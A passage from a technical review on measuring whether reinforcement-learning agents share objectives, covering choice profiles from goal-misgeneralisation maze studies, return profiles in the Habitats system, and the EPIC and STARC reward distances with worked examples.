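Brown and Young built the largest set of such profiles so far. They used training objects in three colours and four shapes, which gives 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent on eight second goals, for 108 agents in total. Agents trained with a distractor object in the maze brought the total to 298. The tests added one colour and two shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs, with 100 episodes per pair. An episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had reached neither object.

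They first asked whether each agent's choices were consistent. They gave every object a score and assumed that the odds of choosing one object over another depend only on the difference between their scores. If an agent chooses crosses over rings at odds of 3 to 1, and rings over diamonds at 3 to 1, it should choose crosses over diamonds at 9 to 1. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted its more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs (standard error 0.18 percentage points), excluding near-ties where the observed rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Training had not rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, so this is good evidence that the profiles have a simple structure.

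The profiles also revealed differences that success on the final task would not. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds, which an agent trained only on red crosses did not have.

Brown and Young use the KL divergence to compare an agent's observed choices with choices predicted from its training history, not to compare two agents. The divergence averaged 0.153 for training histories not used to fit the prediction model, compared with 0.368 for a prediction that all three outcomes are equally likely. Total variation is safer for comparing two agents, because the KL divergence can be infinite when an outcome is missing from one agent's 100 episodes.

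The study used only one seed per training history, so it has no noise floor, and a difference between two profiles could come from the training goals or the seed. However, the accurate predictions for new histories show that the goals explain much of the variation.

### The same training with a different seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in similar mazes. They changed only the seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes, and then tested each agent in the same 1,000 new mazes.

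Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, although several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. All the agents were trained the same way, so changing the seed alone could reverse an agent's choice.

For judging whether a new training method changes what agents pursue, this variation is the noise floor, so one agent per method isn't enough.

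Training with a few extra seeds can still miss rare cases. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

### Separating incompetence from preference

Suppose a fourth policy, D, reaches the blue cross in 10 episodes, the red ring in 1 and neither in 89. B reaches the cross just as rarely, but it goes to the ring instead. The total variation distance from A is 0.85 for B and 0.87 for D, so the distance alone doesn't show whether a policy prefers a different target or fails to reach either one.

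One remedy is to calculate preferences only from the episodes in which the policy reached an object. The share of these that ended at the cross is 97% for A, 10% for B and 91% for D. D now looks like A, but its figure comes from only 11 episodes and has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Reports should therefore give the rate of reaching any object beside the preference. Brown and Young report results with and without the "neither" outcome. Their scoring system treats "neither" as another option with a score of zero, so a negative score for an object means that the agent is more likely to reach nothing than to reach that object.

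Reaching an object doesn't prove competence, since a random policy usually reaches one eventually. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used episode length as a separate measure of ability. Their trained agents averaged about 4 steps and random ones 96. An agent that chose each object half the time in 4 steps would be competent but have no preference, while one that took 96 steps might just be wandering. The average can be misleading, because an agent that solved most mazes in 4 steps but got stuck in the rest could average 200.

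An agent may also fail to choose an object because it can't see the object. In an earlier version of this experiment by other researchers, shrinking the image for the agent made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. An agent could therefore reach the gem more often without preferring it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redesigned the maze and the objects to remove this difference.

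Some choices are accidents. In one test with a yellow line and an invisible object, the agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so a rate of 80% counted as a full preference. The rate of accidental contact depends on the route, so motor style can affect a choice profile. A policy that keeps to the walls may run into a different number of unwanted objects than one that cuts through the middle. Placing the objects in different directions from the agent's starting point would reduce the problem.

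A capability check can't settle every case. An agent that ignores the blue cross may be able to reach it but prefer something else, or may never have learned to recognise it as a possible goal. If the agent reaches the cross quickly when nothing else is available, poor navigation is probably not why it fails to choose the cross beside a ring. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly separate acting capably from using that capability for the intended goal.

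### Return profiles

A return profile lists a policy's returns under a fixed set of reward functions. Unlike a choice profile, it can also measure outcomes that vary by degree, such as distance travelled or energy used.

As an example, the panel below tests the charger policies with three reward functions. The first rewards each step begun in the left room, the second rewards each step begun in the right room, and the third rewards each move from the hall into a room. Returns use a discount factor of 0.9.

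| Policy | In the left room | In the right room | Entering a room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Coin | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Shuttle | 4.7 | 0 | 5.3 |

The first two columns are enough to separate Left, Right and Coin, which the task's original reward can't tell apart.

In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) use return profiles to build varied collections of policies. Language models write reward functions as short programs, and a learning algorithm trains one policy on each. The system then scores every policy under every reward in the population to produce a "cross-fitness matrix", in which each row is one policy's return profile.

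Rewards can have very different scales, so Habitats rescales each column to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. It then calculates the cosine distance between rows (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them). In the charger example, the first two columns rescale to (1, 0) for Left, (0, 1) for Right and (0.53, 0) for Shuttle. Left is at distance 1 from Right but 0 from Shuttle, because cosine distance ignores a profile's overall size. Adding the third column changes the profiles to (1, 0, 0) for Left and (0.53, 0, 1) for Shuttle, which are 0.53 apart.

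The panel therefore determines which differences the profile can show. When every reward depends only on the current state and action, a return profile equals the policy's successor features, up to a constant factor, with the rewards as the features. It can't distinguish policies with the same occupancy measure, however many such rewards the panel contains. Rewards in Habitats can also depend on earlier events in the episode, so they could distinguish Repeat from Independent, which differ only in how they combine two corridor choices.

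Scores on a panel of rewards can depend on motor style. Some of the rewards in Habitats led a simulated cheetah to crawl forward, jump on the spot or gallop backwards. If the panel rewards particular ways of moving, two policies with the same destination can have very different profiles. A panel that tests for an objective should contain rewards for the candidate outcomes, and the test environments must let a policy achieve one of those outcomes without the others.

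A high score also doesn't identify the reward that a policy learned from. In one run in a card game, a policy trained to satisfy one set of arithmetic rules did better under several other rewards than the policies trained on those rewards. Its profile showed what it could achieve, which was more than it had been trained to do.

Habitats checks for competence by counting a policy as "grounded" if its return under its own reward exceeds the average for random behaviour by more than half a standard deviation. This standard is lenient, since about 31% of a random policy's individual episodes would meet it if its returns were normally distributed. To survive, a policy must also earn the highest return in the population under its own reward.

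To count distinct policies, Habitats rounds every number in a profile to one decimal place and counts the different profiles. The rounding acts as an unstated threshold and, like any binning, can separate close values while grouping others that are further apart: 0.54 and 0.56 count as different, but 0.46 and 0.54 count as the same. The rescaling can also exaggerate small differences. If every policy's return under some reward lies between 9.00 and 9.01, the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1, even if the gap is only sampling noise.

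Across four environments, the final populations in Habitats had an average cosine distance of 0.38. A version without population-level planning reached 0.22, and one that wrote each reward independently reached 0.16. These figures come from different panels, because each method scored its policies under its own rewards. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the profiles can't be compared between generations either. A fixed panel would allow both comparisons, but the choice of panel would still affect which method looked more diverse.

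Another test used ten card tasks chosen before the search began. For each method, a controller learned to switch between 15 of the method's policies. After 10,000 episodes, the controller beat a policy trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes in 62% of comparisons when it used Habitats policies, 53% when it used policies from the version without planning, and 47% when it used policies from independently written rewards. This suggests that the more diverse collection was also more useful, although the test doesn't measure whether its policies have different objectives.

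### Comparing inferred rewards

One can also infer a reward from each policy's behaviour, instead of choosing a panel, and measure the distance between the inferred rewards. This distance should ignore positive scaling and potential-based shaping, since neither changes how policies rank.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that does this. It first converts each reward into a standard form, a step called canonicalisation:

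C(r)(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[ γ r(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − γ r(S,A,S′) ].

Here S and S′ are random states, chosen independently, and A is a random action. As an example, take the charger robot's original and shaped rewards from the previous section, which the table below lists again, and treat the two rooms as a single place. Canonicalisation then takes three steps:

1. For each place, average the reward over all possible next places. The original reward averages 0 in the hall and 1 in the room. The shaped reward averages 4.5 in the hall and −4.5 in the room.
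2. For each move, add 0.9 times the average for the place where it ends and subtract the average for the place where it starts.
3. Subtract 0.9 times the overall average, which is 0.5 for the original reward and 0 for the shaped one.

For entering the room, the original reward gives 0 + 0.9 − 0 − 0.45 = 0.45. The shaped reward gives 9 − 4.05 − 4.5 − 0, which is also 0.45. The two rewards agree on every other move as well:

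| Move | Original | Shaped | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Hall to room | 0 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Room to room | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Room to hall | 1 | −9 | −0.45 |

The robot can't actually stay in the hall. EPIC includes this move because it might be possible in another environment.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of moves and takes √((1−ρ)/2) as the distance. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 between the two rewards above, 1 between either of them and a reward for being in the hall, and 0.71 between uncorrelated rewards.

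Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that also takes account of how the environment works. One member of the family uses the standard form

c(r)(s,a) = E[ r(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ],

where S′ is now the next state that the environment produces, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy. Suppose that policy enters the room and stays there. Under the original reward, V is 9 in the hall and 10 in the room. Under the shaped reward, it is 9 in the hall and 0 in the room. Both rewards then give 0 for entering, 0 for staying and −0.9 for leaving. Dividing each standard form by its size removes the scale, and the last step measures the distance between the results.

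A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in the given environment. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

Two objectives can rank policies identically in one environment and still differ. If the coin never moves, the STARC distance between a reward for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end is zero. Telling them apart requires calculating the distance in an environment where the coin can move. EPIC doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, but to distinguish the two rewards, the transitions it compares must include some with the coin elsewhere.

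Both distances also need a noise floor. In a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of it, although the true distance was 0. They estimated 1.71 between the reward and its exact opposite. The ranking was still correct, but with a threshold of 0.5, two equivalent rewards would have counted as different.

### Where the ambiguity returns

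These distances work well when both rewards are known. When one has to infer the rewards from behaviour, many rewards may fit, and the distance depends on which the inference method selects.

Left and Right are both optimal policies for a reward given in either room. Left is also optimal for a reward given only in the left room, and Right for one given only in the right room. The table shows the EPIC distances between these rewards, with all moves between the three places weighted equally.

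| Reward inferred from Left | Reward inferred from Right | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Either room | Either room | 0 |
| Left room only | Either room | 0.5 |
| Left room only | Right room only | 0.87 |

All the inferred rewards fit the observed behaviour perfectly, so the same two policies can be anywhere from 0 to 0.87 apart.

Cao and colleagues remove some of the ambiguity by assuming that the agent is slightly random and favours better actions according to a known rule. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that such an agent's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and a second change, which STARC also ignores. The second change alters the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average the same.

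But the assumption can make a habit look like an objective. A robot that follows this rule and values both rooms equally should choose each room half the time. If it nearly always goes left, the inference method will assign a higher value to the left room, even if the robot goes left only out of habit and would use the right room just as readily if the left one were closed.

The remaining ambiguity about the reward can matter again when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to a coin or a wall, each half the time. A reward of 1 for the coin and 0 for the wall has the same average as the reverse. If this action is the only way to reach either of them, the two rewards lead to the same behaviour. If the action later always leads to the coin, it earns 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. The paper proves that a reward inferred in one environment can be essentially arbitrary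 for actions whose results change in another.

Experiments by Gleave and colleagues show how serious the problem can be. They used four methods to learn a reward for moving a point around a wall to a goal. Two methods had information about the true reward, either numerical scores or comparisons between trajectories. The other two had only demonstrations, as is usual when someone infers a reward from a policy. The table gives each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, and the return under the true reward of a new policy trained on the learned one. Higher returns are better, and training on the true reward gave −5.2.

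| Source of the learned reward | EPIC distance | Return of a new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores | 0.04 | −5.5 |
| Comparisons between trajectories | 0.07 | −5.6 |
| Demonstrations, reward based on states | 0.57 | −27.3 |
| Demonstrations, reward based on states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 |

The policies that the demonstration-based methods produced while learning their rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as those of policies trained on the true reward. But the inferred rewards were far from the true one, and new policies trained on them failed.

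The moves used to calculate the distance can also hide an error. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage that matched the true reward except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's moves, 0.017 on random moves and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Only the mixture often included paths that went around the wall and then away from the goal. A wider range of moves doesn't always help with learned rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that canonicalisation can then evaluate a learned reward on moves unlike those in its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

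Choice profiles seem the better starting point for deciding whether two unknown policies share an objective, because they require fewer assumptions about how the agent plans and anyone can check the recorded outcomes.

### What the tester has to know

All these tests require some prior suspicion about which goals coincided in training, which is a common objection to them, but the suspicion can be broad. Brown and Young tested all 276 pairs of objects, so they didn't need to guess which object an agent would prefer, though they did have to choose colour and shape as the features to vary.

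Ramanauskas and Şimşek show how that decision can mislead. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. On a black background, an agent that detects the yellow line through the green channel can't see a red line, so it would choose a yellow gem instead and appear to care about colour. A green line looks exactly like the yellow line in the green channel, so the agent might choose it over the gem and appear to care about shape. Both choices would follow from a single rule that doesn't use colour or shape in the way the tester had in mind.

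The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. Agents' choices between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. But among agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel, about half chose a yellow line over a red gem and half did the opposite. The researchers had expected these agents to agree and could not explain the split.

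Consistent choices don't prove that an agent represents a goal internally. The scores in Brown and Young's study summarise what agents did, and a collection of learned reactions to shapes and colours could produce the same scores. This doesn't matter for comparing objectives, which concern outcomes rather than mechanisms, but it does matter for predicting choices in situations unlike any in the test, since two mechanisms that agree on 276 pairs may disagree on the next one. Brown and Young mention attempts to find goal-related circuits inside a maze-solving network, which could provide evidence that isn't available from choices alone.

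A test that describes outcomes too coarsely can miss a real difference between policies. Suppose two delivery robots always bring a parcel to the right door, but one tramples the flower bed on the way. If the test records only deliveries, their profiles are identical. Recording damage to the garden separates them, and blocking the way through the flower bed would show whether the trampling robot seeks out the flowers or just takes the shortest path. But if a tester keeps adding details, the test will eventually again separate policies that differ only in motor style.
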